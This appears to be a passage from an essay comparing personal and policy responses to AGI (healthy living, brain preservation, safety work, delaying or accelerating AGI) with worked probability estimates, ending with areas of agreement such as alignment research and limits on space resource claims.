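| Healthy living | Before AGI | None | About 1 percentage point |
| Brain preservation | Before AGI, if revival is possible | None | None given |
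| Delaying AGI | From AGI | Before AGI | None given |
| Accelerating AGI | Before AGI | From AGI | None given |

The author thinks safety work and healthy living are much better choices than accelerating AGI, probably even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. A person with a 43 per cent chance of seeing ageing cured might want AGI sooner, but acceleration lowers the risk of dying before AGI arrives while raising the risk of dying because of it, and for a young person the second risk is already much larger. This argument assumes that a later AGI would be safer, which the author acknowledges isn't true of every kind of delay. A very old person could also reasonably prefer acceleration.

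Looking after her health can do far more than working on safety to raise a selfish person's chance of seeing ageing cured. About 78 per cent of those who survive AGI reach the cure, so if her work lowered the risk from AGI by three in a million, her chance of seeing the cure would rise by about 2.3 in a million. If healthy living raised her chance of reaching AGI by one percentage point, her chance of seeing the cure would rise by about 48 per cent of that, or 4,800 in a million, which is about 2,000 times as much. The comparison therefore doesn't show that she should work on safety instead of looking after her health. She can do both, but stopping smoking should come before changing career.

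Once other people count, safety work does far more good than her exercise, which mostly helps her. Lowering the risk by three in a million saves an average of 24,000 people now alive. Public health also ranks fairly high for someone who counts everyone now alive, because if healthier living raised each person's chance of living to see AGI by one percentage point, about 80 million more people would do so.

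Brain preservation is harder to assess. Suppose revival has a one-in-ten chance of working, and doctors preserve half of the people who want it. A young person with a 10 per cent chance of dying before AGI would then improve their chance of survival by 0.5 percentage points, or 0.3 after allowing for the risk that AGI kills everyone. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of dying first would gain about 1.8 points after the same adjustment. Preservation is therefore most useful to the people who would otherwise be most eager to hurry AGI. It also gives them a reason to want a safe launch, since nobody will revive them if humanity dies out.

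### Where the standpoints can work together

Preventing a small group from seizing power has the broadest support, because it protects the freedom of people alive now and lets later generations correct mistakes. Alignment research has nearly as much support. An impartial planner who doubts that humans would do better than AIs can still support it as a way to learn what goals AIs have before anyone hands them control.

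The sharpest conflicts are over how quickly to launch, how much power to give AIs, and how much to spend on a future that nobody now alive will see. Some of these conflicts shrink when people look at a specific proposal. For example, both longtermists and people who care only about their own freedom have reason to support legal limits on claims to resources in space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and Forethought points out that a country or company that seized resources within the solar system could use them to dominate everyone else.

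She has no such reason to care who gets the distant galaxies, but she gives up nothing by requiring international agreement before anyone claims them. Forethought suggests adding such a clause to new space laws now, while hardly anyone would object. Longtermists would gain a great deal from it and should ask for it before companies have ships ready to launch.
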